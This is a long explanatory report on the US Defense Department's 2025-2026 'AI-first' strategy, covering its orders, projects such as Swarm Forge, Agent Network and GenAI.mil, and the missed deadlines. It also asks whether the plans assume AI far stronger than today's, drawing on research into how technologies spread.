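# The Pentagon's "AI-first" push, 2025 to 2026, and what it assumes about future AI

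## The department, its AI push and the question about its assumptions

The United States Department of Defense runs the country's armed forces and has about three million military and civilian personnel. Since 2025 its leaders have been trying to make it what they call an "AI-first" force, which redesigns its office work and ways of fighting around artificial intelligence instead of adding AI to existing procedures. They have ordered faster adoption, given the whole workforce access to commercial chatbots through a platform called GenAI.mil, and reorganised the offices responsible for AI.

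These measures fit two different expectations about AI. An official who thinks AI will soon outdo people at most kinds of work and upend the balance of military power has reason to hurry. So does an official who thinks AI is a useful tool that gets somewhat better every few months and that the department has been slow to adopt. The two would disagree about how much to spend on keeping very capable systems under control, how firmly to build procedures around the models of 2026, and whether anyone needs to watch for a sudden jump in ability. The question here is which expectation, if either, lies behind the push.

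### The name and the people

The department currently has two names. President Donald Trump brought back the older one, "Department of War", in an executive order of 5 September 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025). The order makes this a "secondary title" that officials may use in correspondence, public statements, ceremonies and non-statutory documents. References to the Department of Defense in law stand until Congress amends them. The older name dates from 1789, when George Washington signed the act establishing a Department of War, and was used until 1947.

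By mid-November 2026, Congress had come close to making the name change permanent but had not done so. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put the new name into its version of the annual defense bill, a week after its House counterpart did the same, according to Military Times' *Senate committee backs Department of War name change* (2026). AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026) reports that the full House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The House version would replace the old titles across federal laws and records, while the Senate committee's version would change particular provisions of the US Code, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law* (2026). Parnell, the department's spokesman, was still pressing Congress to act in late October. On 17 November the two chambers had yet to negotiate and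 pass a common bill, and Democrats were about to take over both, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The legal name is therefore still Department of Defense. Both names refer to the same institution, which this report calls "the department" from here on.

Three officials come up repeatedly. Pete Hegseth, a former television host, is the secretary and issued the main AI orders. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, is under secretary for research and engineering. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, report his view that the department has historically underused AI and now needs to bring it into the whole workforce quickly. Cameron Stanley, the AI chief, runs the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the department's central AI office.

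### Where "AI-first" comes from

The policy behind the phrase "AI-first" is older than the department's use of it. On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", told agencies to review everything they had done under President Biden's AI order, and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The order doesn't contain the phrase "AI-first" or any view of how capable AI will become. It uses an existing statute's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, from a spam filter to the most advanced chatbot.

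The advisers delivered the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in July. In the introduction, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio hope for "An industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once." Their examples are more modest: new materials and drugs, new forms of education and media, and the reading of ancient scrolls. They also promise that AI will complement American workers, not replace them. According to the plan, AI is held back less by the supply of models and tools than by their slow adoption, above all in large, established institutions. The plan calls for a "try-first" culture to fix this.

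In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, the White House calls for the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively" while keeping its use secure and reliable. In a recommendation close to the later meaning of "AI-first", it says the Pentagon should list priority workflows for automation and, once it has successfully automated one, try to switch permanently to the AI version. It also instructs every federal agency to give frontier language models, as far as practicable, to all employees whose work could benefit from them.

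When it launched GenAI.mil on 9 December, the War Department (2025) said the platform "cultivates an 'AI-first' workforce" and presented it as a delivery on the July plan. The slogan was already nearly a decade old in business. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was talking in 2016 about a move from a mobile-first to an AI-first world. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, describes the three memos on AI, data and innovation that followed on 9 January 2026 and Hegseth's speech on 12 January. In one of the memos, the AI strategy, Hegseth cites both the executive order and the action plan and defines "AI-first". Becoming AI-first, according to the strategy (Department of War, 2026), means asking how procedures and operational concepts would look "if current AI technology existed when they were created",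 and then reinventing them to match. Read literally, the word "current" means redesigning around AI that already exists.

The main dates, up to November 2026:

- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on AI dominance.
- 23 July 2025: the White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- 5 September 2025: Trump authorises "Department of War" as a secondary title.
- 9 December 2025: the department launches GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini as its first model.
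- 9 January 2026: the department issues the AI strategy and two companion memos.
- 22 July 2026: the House passes a defense bill that would make the new name law.
- September 2026: federal agencies begin to use the label "super intelligence" for AI of any kind.
- 13 November 2026: the department renames the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office.

### Terms for present and future AI

Officials, companies and researchers use the same few words for AI, often with different things in mind.

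A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude. The British government used a similar definition for its AI Safety Summit in 2023, with the most advanced models of the day as the threshold. Because the definition is relative, the models that qualify change over time. An official who promises staff the latest frontier models is counting on the models to improve, but not by any particular amount.

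In the AI industry, an "agent" now usually means a model with tools and a goal that carries out several steps with little or no human input between them. It might search a set of files, draft an order from them and send it on. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent far more broadly as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, which includes a thermostat.

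Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. For a military subject, it makes sense to include a change of that size in military power. The definition concerns the AI's effects and does not require it to think like a person, so very large numbers of cheap autonomous drones might conceivably qualify even if they were unintelligent in most respects.

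Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, but people disagree on how capable a system must be to qualify. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, instead proposes a series of levels, in which a "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system could meet DeepMind's "competent" standard but not OpenAI's, for instance by doing well on separate tasks while being unable to hold down a job. A claim that AGI has arrived, or is five years off, therefore means little without a stated definition.

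Superintelligence is further off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess engine doesn't meet that definition, however well it plays, and an AI system doesn't meet it just because an agency labels it "super intelligence", the official two-word label in autumn 2026.

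### AI as a "normal technology"

Some researchers think that planning around those last two terms is a mistake. The best-known statement of this position is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. They use "normal" to include technologies that can remake an economy, such as electricity and the internet. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, an autonomous and potentially superintelligent actor that people would have to contain.

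Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an invention takes time to have its full effects. Researchers improve AI methods, developers build products on them, and people and organisations then have to adopt the products and rearrange their work. Each stage has its own pace, and the last is limited by how fast institutions can change. The standard example is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, and the large gains came decades later, when they redesigned the whole factory around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, over decades, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In discussing superintelligence, they focus on how much power people give a system rather than how intelligent it is, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and checking AI.

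The opposing view is that sufficiently capable AI would bypass the slow stage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that agents would come to resemble remote workers, whom an employer could take on without redesigning much first. He also expected AI to speed up AI research, and superintelligence to give the country that had it a decisive military advantage. The two sides disagree about whether adoption is slow because of how institutions work, which better models would not change, or because models still need a lot of help.

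Hegseth's definition of "AI-first" fits surprisingly well with the first camp's view. It calls for redesigning procedures as though today's AI had always been there, much as factories had to be redesigned around electricity, but it tries to do this faster than the decades the factories took. However, the White House treats slow adoption in dangerous settings as the bottleneck, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as partly a safeguard. They also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, so their essay can't be used directly as a forecast for the department.

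### Five marks of a plan that expects much stronger AI

Officials talk of revolutions and races whether or not they expect AI to become far stronger than today's, so what a document commits people to do is a better guide to what they expect. Five signs in a plan would show that the people who wrote it expected far stronger AI. This test is the reference's own and follows no published standard.

1. They name capabilities beyond today's. "More powerful AI" is too vague to count; an agent that can run a month-long cyber operation without help would do.
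2. They put dates or odds on those capabilities, even wide ones.
3. They make some part of the plan depend on them, so that a budget, a force design or a deadline would be wrong if the capabilities never came.
4. They provide for keeping control of such systems, for example through research on oversight or rules on what an agent may do unsupervised.
5. They assign someone to watch for the capabilities and report on them.

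Some of these marks are stronger evidence than others. The fourth can appear in a plan whose writers expect nothing dramatic, because present-day models are unreliable enough to justify a good deal of control research on their own. An office told to track frontier models might likewise be doing ordinary market research. The second and third marks are harder to explain away, since few people commit money to a forecast they don't hold. A missing mark is weaker evidence than a present one, because Hegseth's strategy has a classified annex where planners may keep their boldest expectations. But if the public text leaves an expectation out, most of the workforce hasn't been asked to prepare for it.

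The July 2025 action plan is a useful test case because the department traces its own push to it. The plan perhaps half meets the first mark. The White House mentions "the vastly expanded capabilities AI systems could have in the future" and breakthroughs that may change what is possible, but it doesn't specify them, and neither passage includes a date or a probability. The plan meets the third mark weakly. Those future capabilities are one of two reasons given for building military and intelligence data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states; the other is that AI is already good at processing raw intelligence. For the fourth mark, the plan has the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the department's research arm for high-risk technology, lead a programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces what it does), control and robustness. The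 stated reason is that developers often cannot explain the models they have now. The plan meets the fifth mark most clearly, because it assigns named agencies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects.

None of that is in the chapter on adoption within the department. That chapter's recommendations cover staff skills, a virtual proving ground, workflow automation, priority access to computing power in an emergency, and AI teaching at the senior military colleges. None of them requires a better model than those on sale in 2025.

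## What the Hegseth memos order

### The 2025 memos on the Army and on drones

Hegseth set a deadline for military AI more than eight months before he issued an AI strategy. In a memo dated 30 April 2025, the Department of Defense's *Army Transformation and Acquisition Reform* (2025), he told the Army to enable "AI-driven command and control" at its theater, corps and division headquarters by 2027. The order takes up one line of the memo, which is mostly about merging headquarters, cancelling outdated equipment and changing how the Army buys things. Command and control means piecing together what is happening, deciding what units should do about it and getting orders to them. Hegseth doesn't explain how much of that work AI would drive. The wording might cover anything from software that sorts incoming reports for a general's staff to software that plans the battle.

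Hegseth was more forceful about small drones in his 10 July memo, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (Department of Defense, 2025). He wants every squad to have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026, and the United States to dominate in small drones by the end of 2027. He mostly tries to achieve this by removing rules. Colonels and Navy captains may buy and test small drones on their own authority. Units account for the drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. The boards that approve weapons must answer a request to arm a drone within 30 days, and contracting officers are rated partly on speed of delivery.

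AI plays only a small part in the drone memo. Units are supposed to log their drones' data every day so that engineers can retrain the models overnight, and an AI tool will search the list of approved parts. The memo's argument about risk carried over into the later AI strategy. Hegseth writes that drone technology is advancing so fast that "our major risk is risk-avoidance".

For its drone programme, the department runs competitions called Gauntlets, in which vendors' drones fly missions designed by troops. After the first, it planned to order 30,000 one-way attack drones for about $150 million (roughly $5,000 each), with delivery over five months, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Deliveries started slowly. UAS Vision's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* reports that when the second Gauntlet was starting, the services had accepted a first batch and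 the department had shipped nearly 2,000 more. In September the department said it would buy about 60,000 from the second round's winners, according to Harper (2026), *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*. Orders alone won't meet Hegseth's deadline, which is for squads to have drones.

The effort has since expanded beyond the memo. Owen West, the point of contact listed in the July 2025 memo, now heads Project Agincourt. In December 2026, the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

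### The January 2026 strategy and how Hegseth presented it

The six-page AI strategy is dated 9 January 2026, but the department released it and the two companion memos on the evening of 12 January, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*.

In the strategy, issued by the Department of War, Hegseth calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future". He identifies the other competitors only as "adversaries". Aschenbrenner described a race to superintelligence, but Hegseth gives no end point. In his view, the department has to keep moving faster than its opponents, and it relies on the private companies that build the models for that speed.

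To do this, he says the department should let its people experiment with the leading American models, clear away bureaucratic obstacles, invest where the United States is already strong (computing, capital markets, and data from two decades of military operations), and run seven Pace-Setting Projects as examples for everyone else. He doesn't give a total for the funding, which comes from existing AI programmes, the One Big Beautiful Bill (Trump's 2025 budget law), and a reserve that leaders can direct to urgent work.

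Hegseth presented all this on 12 January at SpaceX's factory in Texas, where Elon Musk introduced him and spoke briefly about making *Star Trek* real. In the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, Hegseth spent far more time on the department's habits than on AI. He complained of committees that never decide, projects nobody owns, and a culture that never admits failure and therefore never learns. He held up SpaceX as the model and borrowed Musk's method of questioning every requirement, deleting the dumb ones and accelerating. He addressed the question "what have you accomplished this week?" to Musk and said the projects would have to answer it.

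When Hegseth did talk about AI, he made large but not very specific claims. He said it could "disrupt and transform every area of human endeavor", and that to win, the department would have to discover new ways of fighting rather than sprinkle AI onto old tactics "like digital pixie dust". He came closest to describing these new ways when he promised quarterly "combat labs", in which forces would fight each other using AI-coordinated swarms, agents that defend computer networks, and command spread across many points. He also announced that Grok, xAI's model, would join GenAI.mil later that month. He didn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

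### The seven projects

Each Pace-Setting Project has one leader and a sponsoring organisation. The leader shows progress every month to Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, and to Emil Michael, and the product's intended users had to demonstrate it within six months. Cameron Stanley, the AI chief, said in March 2026 that his office had three aims for the projects, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*: to get tools to troops quickly, to find out what slows delivery, and to identify what is ready to spread across the force. The second aim makes the projects harder to judge from outside, because one that found and removed a six-month delay in security approvals would count as a success, but the public would probably never hear of it.

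Swarm Forge is a recurring competition in which military units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with, and against, AI-enabled systems. The systems tried so far have been drones. On 8 January, the day before the strategy's date, troops at Camp Blanding in Florida flew four small drones, some of them carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks. One drone led the other three, and a single operator commanded them, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). A defense official called it the first swarm on American soil to strike targets with live explosives. When asked, the official did not specify whether or how the swarm had used AI.

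On 16 March the department's AI office called for proposals for the next, more demanding stage in the CDAO's *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026). According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (2026), the office planned quarterly trials, known as Crucibles, to produce packages of drones, software and tactics ready to pass to units within 90 days. A swarm had to include at least four drones operating at once. Officials wanted it to carry out a whole mission autonomously, such as finding and destroying a target, even under jamming and without GPS. AI agents would divide the roles among the machines, with no central controller for an enemy to knock out. Operators would intervene as little as possible, though the swarm would stay under "meaningful human command". The office also admitted that the United States had neither the inventory nor the doctrine to use cheap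 robots in large numbers, but the solicitation didn't explicitly address how Swarm Forge would supply the doctrine.

The office chose 25 companies for a Crucible in June. Lockheed Martin, one of the 25, says on its website that its swarm software was demonstrated there in both attack and defence. The department does not appear to have published scores from the event or said which packages, if any, have gone to operational units.

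The Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026. It uses AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. According to the department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for a commander within seconds. Palantir, whose software underpins the department's existing Maven Smart System, supplies the command-and-control base, and a newer firm called Lumbra supplies the technology for coordinating agents. The first partners are the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The department says the system does not select or strike targets by itself.

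The launch came before the six-month deadline but didn't quite fulfill Hegseth's order. Much of the announcement is in the future tense: the system "will significantly decrease" the time between spotting a development and acting on it, and it "will be subject to" testing. The announcement includes no measurements of time saved and no account of a commander using the system. It promises human control, but an officer who gets a short list of options in seconds is deciding only among those the agents have selected.

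Much less is known about Ender's Foundry. It takes its name from Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy wins a war he believes is a simulation. The strategy promises AI-enabled simulation with feedback loops to both development and operations. This probably means that engineers would test a new system against a simulated enemy, correct it and test it again, while planners would try out tactics in the same simulation and update it with what happened when troops used them. AI could play the enemy, or run far more battles than human players could.

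Open Arsenal is meant to help the military turn technical intelligence, which is knowledge of how foreign equipment works, into capabilities faster. Hegseth wants to turn "intel into weapons in hours not years". New missiles can't be built that quickly, but Breaking Defense suggests that the phrase may refer to rapid updates of the software and data files in existing weapons. For example, if analysts learned that an enemy radar's signal had changed, an update could enable a missile or jammer to recognise the new signal.

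Project Grant is the least clearly described of the seven projects. It would move deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". A static posture might be a brigade stationed in an allied country to discourage an attack. Dynamic pressure might be a series of smaller moves, with AI estimating how the opponent reacted to each and suggesting the next. This interpretation is a guess based on a single sentence that could describe several other projects equally well.

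GenAI.mil is the only one of the seven that was already public when the strategy came out. Its models were then cleared only for sensitive but unclassified material, and Hegseth ordered the department to extend the platform to all classification levels. The department counts more than 1.3 million users so far, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

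Enterprise Agents is supposed to produce a "playbook" for building AI agents quickly and securely and using them in the department's back offices. The department's staff built more than 100,000 agents in five weeks with a Google tool on GenAI.mil, according to an unnamed official cited by the Potomac Officers Club. That count doesn't show that anyone has written a playbook, which should explain which tasks to give an agent, which data it may touch and how to check its work. In its summer 2026 round-up of the projects, the Potomac Officers Club reported concrete activity for Swarm Forge, Agent Network and GenAI.mil, but little beyond the strategy's own descriptions for Enterprise Agents, Ender's Foundry, Open Arsenal and Project Grant.

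### Data, computing and hiring

The rest of the strategy applies to the whole department. The firmest orders concern data, because a model without access to supply records is of little use for planning supplies. The services and agencies had been required since May 2021 to keep catalogs of their data and how to access it. Hegseth gave them 30 days to send current versions to the CDAO, and told the department's intelligence side to open equivalent routes to its own data. The CDAO may now order the release of any of the department's data to people with the right clearance and a valid purpose. An office that refuses must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days.

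At SpaceX, Hegseth added a threat: where barriers persisted, the deputy secretary could, within the law, reassign or dismiss people and withhold money, because "data hoarding is now a national security risk". The old instruction had existed for almost five years, so the main change is that someone can now overrule a refusal. He didn't discuss the security risks of sharing data. Separate databases slow down spies too, and the more data an AI system can reach, the more damage it can do if compromised.

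Hegseth promises "substantial resources" to expand computing capacity, from data centres to equipment at the front, but doesn't specify how much money or capacity. The department will draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing, help set security standards for new data centres, and use the computing platform of the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme for AI in science. In the speech, Hegseth also mentioned data centres on military land and Trump's proposed $1.5 trillion defence budget for fiscal 2027, but that figure covers the entire department and doesn't show AI's share.

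Hegseth told the department to use its special hiring and pay powers to attract technical staff. He gave each component 60 days to submit a plan, and the under secretary for personnel then had 30 days to approve, reject or change it.

### Model parity, usage metrics and exercises

Under the heading "AI Model Parity", Hegseth writes that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old". The CDAO must agree a schedule with AI companies that lets the department deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release, and the ability to keep that pace becomes a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A related order requires AI systems to have open, modular interfaces, so the department can replace one component without the original contractor's help. Both orders treat any particular model as temporary, and neither depends on how good its replacement will be.

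The orders on measurement may matter more in the long run because they determine who gets money. The CDAO must measure how quickly the seven projects deploy their products, how much people use AI systems, and how that use affects their missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the usage and impact figures. Usage is much easier to measure because log-ins are recorded, while judging whether AI improved a plan requires someone to compare it with the plan a staff would have made without AI. If the CDAO can't measure impact well, managers who want to keep their budgets will have a reason to maximise use for its own sake.

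Hegseth applies similar pressure to exercises. Each service chief and combatant commander must appoint an AI integration lead, who works with the CDAO to develop the technology and the tactics together. The Joint Staff must name a senior official to follow the services' progress and report to Hegseth every quarter. If an exercise doesn't "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems, the department's cost-assessment office will review its funding. The strategy doesn't define "meaningfully", so a commander might meet the requirement by redesigning an exercise around drone swarms or by giving the staff a chatbot for writing orders.

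Hegseth also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive rules that hinder AI, told officials to accept the risks of "imperfect alignment", and ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" terms. Holland & Knight warned contractors that those terms could conflict with the safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies common in commercial AI.

### The deadlines and what became of them

Most of the strategy's deadlines run from 9 January. Hegseth added one in his speech three days later, giving the CDAO 30 days to define its measures of deployment speed.

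| Date in 2026 | What was due | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Each service, command and agency names at least three projects to follow the first seven | Never reported |
| 8 February | Components deliver data catalogs, and the intelligence side opens routes to its data | Never reported |
| 8 February | Service chiefs and combatant commanders appoint AI integration leads | Never reported |
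| 11 February | The CDAO defines measures of deployment speed (from the speech) | Never reported |
| 10 March | Components submit AI hiring plans | Never reported |
| 9 April | The personnel under secretary rules on plans submitted on the last day | Never reported |
| 9 April | The CDAO sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models | Never reported |
| 8 July | "Any lawful use" language goes into all contracts for AI services | No confirmation that it covers every contract |
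| 9 July | Users give first demonstrations of the seven projects | Met by GenAI.mil, which was in use from December 2025; probably met by Swarm Forge, with its June trial; Agent Network launched in June, with no user demonstration reported; nothing reported for the other four |

"Never reported" means that no public statement of the outcome is known. Hegseth didn't require anyone to publish results, and the monthly reports go to Feinberg and Michael, so outsiders can't tell which of these deadlines the department met or hold it to them. Hegseth promised "transparent metrics for results" on the model of commercial AI, but the figures made public are mostly counts of users, agents and companies.

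Hegseth set no deadline for several of his most consequential orders to the CDAO, which were to agree on its schedule with the AI companies, start measuring usage and impact, and say what counts as a robust experiment with AI.

### The five marks applied to the strategy

The strategy names few new abilities that AI would need. Hegseth expects AI to "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade", a prediction about warfare that could come true through wider use of existing AI. He says models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day" but doesn't say what smarter models will be able to do. The most ambitious specific goal is Open Arsenal's move from years to hours, and if that means updating software, it may not need a much better model than those of 2026. The public text mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence.

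Hegseth doesn't give dates or odds for any future AI capability. His only forecast with a time frame is "the next decade", which fits both a sudden leap in 2028 and ten years of gradual change. The precise dates are all for things that people in the department must do.

Almost all of Hegseth's orders would still make sense if AI progress had stopped on the day he signed them. The department would still want to catalogue its data, write its hiring plans and coordinate its drones, and it would still have years of work redesigning procedures around "current AI technology", as his definition of "AI-first" requires. It would have no new models to deploy under the model parity rule, and the expansion of computing might turn out to be too large, though he commits to no size. Better models would help the plan, but no budget, force design or deadline in the public text depends on them.

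If a company released a model in 2027 that could run a month-long cyber operation without help, the CDAO would be under orders to make sure the department could deploy it within 30 days. Other rules on testing might slow this down, unless the monthly board waived them, but the strategy doesn't require anyone to consider whether such a model needs different handling from the last one. Hegseth mentions alignment only to say that imperfect alignment is the smaller risk, and he doesn't order research on oversight or limit what an agent may do alone. The word "interpretable" appears once, in the description of Project Grant, where it refers to the results of pressure on an adversary.

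The strategy comes closer to assigning someone to watch for new AI capabilities, but it doesn't do so. The CDAO ranks the department's AI efforts by speed and impact, and the Joint Staff's official follows the services' ideas for using AI in war. Hegseth said at SpaceX that Michael would tell him every day "whether we are gaining or losing" the competition in technology. All three track how well the department is adopting AI or competing, and none has the job of reporting that AI itself has crossed some threshold. Hegseth aligns the strategy with the White House's action plan, which already assigns agencies to study foreign frontier AI, and he may have seen no need to repeat that assignment.

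According to the strategy, its classified annexes outline "special initiatives" that the department will also accelerate. These could include a programme to control advanced agents, or a force design that only makes sense with much stronger AI, so the absence of such plans from the public text is weak evidence that the department has none.

The forecasts may also be missing because officials doubt they can predict AI, rather than because they are keeping their predictions secret. At SpaceX, Hegseth accused the old system of "the hubris to assume that you can easily predict the future", and in the strategy he describes innovation in AI as "dynamic and unpredictable". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Jake Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary under Michael, told a conference on the day of the strategy that he would never have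 predicted the department's position even six months earlier, and asked, "Where will we be six months from now?" Officials who think like this might leave out capabilities and dates on principle, and build an organisation that can absorb whatever arrives. That is a reasonable way to plan under uncertainty, but it wouldn't explain why no one is assigned to check what new models can do, since officials have more reason to check if they can't predict the answer.

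## Three readings of what the push expects from AI

There are three ways to read Hegseth's orders. On the tool reading, officials regard AI as a useful tool and want everyone to have it soon. On the preparation reading, they are getting ready for AI far stronger than anything on the market. On the no-forecast reading, they have no particular expectation about future AI and are keeping pace with the AI companies or trying to impress Congress and China.

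Only the tool reading has well-placed advocates who argued for its premises with the Pentagon in mind. The premises of the other two readings come mostly from people writing about superintelligence, or about AI and state power in general. The application of those premises to the push is this report's own.

### A tool the department has been slow to pick up

On 6 December 2025, three days before GenAI.mil opened, Emil Michael told the Reagan Defense Forum that the department was "vastly under-utilizing AI relative to the general population", according to Nextgov's *More AI tools coming in days or weeks, Pentagon R&D chief says* (2025). He was comparing the department's three million people with civilians who had ChatGPT on their phones, not with what the Chinese army might have in 2028. The department could close that gap entirely with AI that already existed.

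His remedy was to hand out the tools. Nextgov's *Pentagon research official wants to have AI on every desktop* (2025) reports that at a Politico event three months earlier, he wanted this done in six to nine months. By December, wide deployment topped his list of critical technologies, which he had just cut from 14 to six. DefenseScoop's *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale* (2025) describes the three uses he had in mind. These were office work like that of any large organisation; intelligence, where satellites collect more than analysts can look at; and warfighting, by which he meant logistics, planning, modelling and simulation. He expected people to learn by using the tools and to come up with innovations themselves. Little of this depends on models much better than those of 2025.

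Research supports the view Michael expressed as a manager. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gain power from a new technology more by spreading it widely than by inventing it first. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, excerpted in the Elliott School's *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), he calls diffusion a "humbler undertaking" without which even extraordinary advances won't matter. He thinks leaders in Washington and Beijing have learned the wrong lesson from earlier industrial revolutions. According to *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of his book, they treat the competition as a scramble for the next great discovery, and the race to AGI is one example.

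The military version of the theory is in *Engines of Power*, where Ding and Dafoe (2021) start from the economists' idea of a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, finds many kinds of use in many industries, and pays off fully only once other technologies have changed to fit it. Computers qualify. Aircraft engines don't, because they have too few uses. When a general-purpose technology reaches a military, Ding and Dafoe expect three things of its effects:

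- They are broad, with many separate applications instead of one decisive weapon.
- They are slow to arrive.
- They are partly indirect, because a more productive civilian industry can also build more ships and shells.

The militaries that gain most are those that can draw on a strong civilian base of engineers, firms and infrastructure.

Their main case is electricity. The dynamo dates from 1871 and the steam turbine generator from 1884. Armed forces came to use electricity for wireless, searchlights, submarine propulsion and gunnery, but it took many decades to spread through their branches. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from taking full advantage of electrification. Russia didn't reach Britain's 1910 level of power generation per person until 1930. The equivalent mistake today would be to build a superb AI weapon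 for a force whose planners and mechanics still worked as they did in 2015.

Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, focuses on organisations instead of economies. In his adoption-capacity theory, how fast a military adopts a technology depends on money and on how much the military has to reorganise. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he suggested that commercially driven AI would probably reach militaries around the world quickly, making it hard for a first mover to keep its advantage in narrow AI. Ding and Dafoe cite him for a view they reject. They think laggards don't catch up automatically, because a long period of adoption favours whoever has the strongest industrial base. They and Horowitz disagree about how long an American lead would last, but on either view, having the best models is not enough. A Modern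 War Institute article raises the same doubt about breakthroughs in American laboratories.

Horowitz also applies the argument directly to the department in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025), written with Radha Plumb, a former head of the CDAO. They claim that adoption will determine whether the American or the Chinese military wins the current AI race. Their examples are fairly ordinary: writing a contract in hours instead of weeks, predicting maintenance problems, and helping command centres process data. They say one command-and-control programme had a first usable version in 18 months and was deployed worldwide six months later because the people running it changed the procedures along with the technology. They also think the department doesn't have to choose between adopting AI quickly and using it responsibly.

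The most thorough application is *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, by Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer. Steckler (2026) builds on both Ding and Horowitz and sorts the obstacles into eight groups, from unsolved technical problems to oversight. One example, from his own career, is the Army's pairing of drones with Apache helicopters. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force used the pairing and treated the drones as combat power in their own right. The brigade's commander said this raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95. When the Army tried the pairing again from 2014, it used the drones mainly as extra eyes for the helicopter pilots. It continued until 2025, even though units had begun leaving the drones behind when they deployed, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for sticking with the scheme.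 "AI-first" is meant to break this habit of adding new machines to old procedures.

Steckler also cites the war with Iran as a recent example of great speed without transformation. An intelligence official said the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 after adding Anthropic's Claude. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. Steckler judges that the faster strikes brought neither strategic success nor a change in how America fights.

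He still wants the department to hurry. In a total war with China, political will would remove most of the obstacles, but it wouldn't produce drone parts that nobody outside China makes or a doctrine that nobody has written. That work has to be done beforehand. This may be the best argument for haste that doesn't depend on AI models improving.

Diffusion research supports the department's aim better than its timetable, though. Ding told ChinaFile that the military effects of AI might take decades to spread, and that the surest way to benefit was to give the armed forces access to a broad base of AI engineers. CSET's brief *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* likewise argues that success depends on keeping people who can make AI work inside ordinary units. Yet the department lost roughly 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025, by Steckler's account. The CDAO lost senior leaders and technical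 staff, and DefenseScoop reports that Michael was setting aside time on "recruiting Tuesdays" to replace them. An official who followed Ding's and CSET's advice would probably have hired engineers before distributing chatbots, but officials can think of AI as a tool and still introduce it badly.

People who think of AI as a tool can also describe it in grand terms. In *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military*, Rebecca Grant of the Lexington Institute, a defense think tank, describes GenAI.mil as the military's next revolution. By this she means giving troops AI agents, and companies already sold most of the products she discusses.

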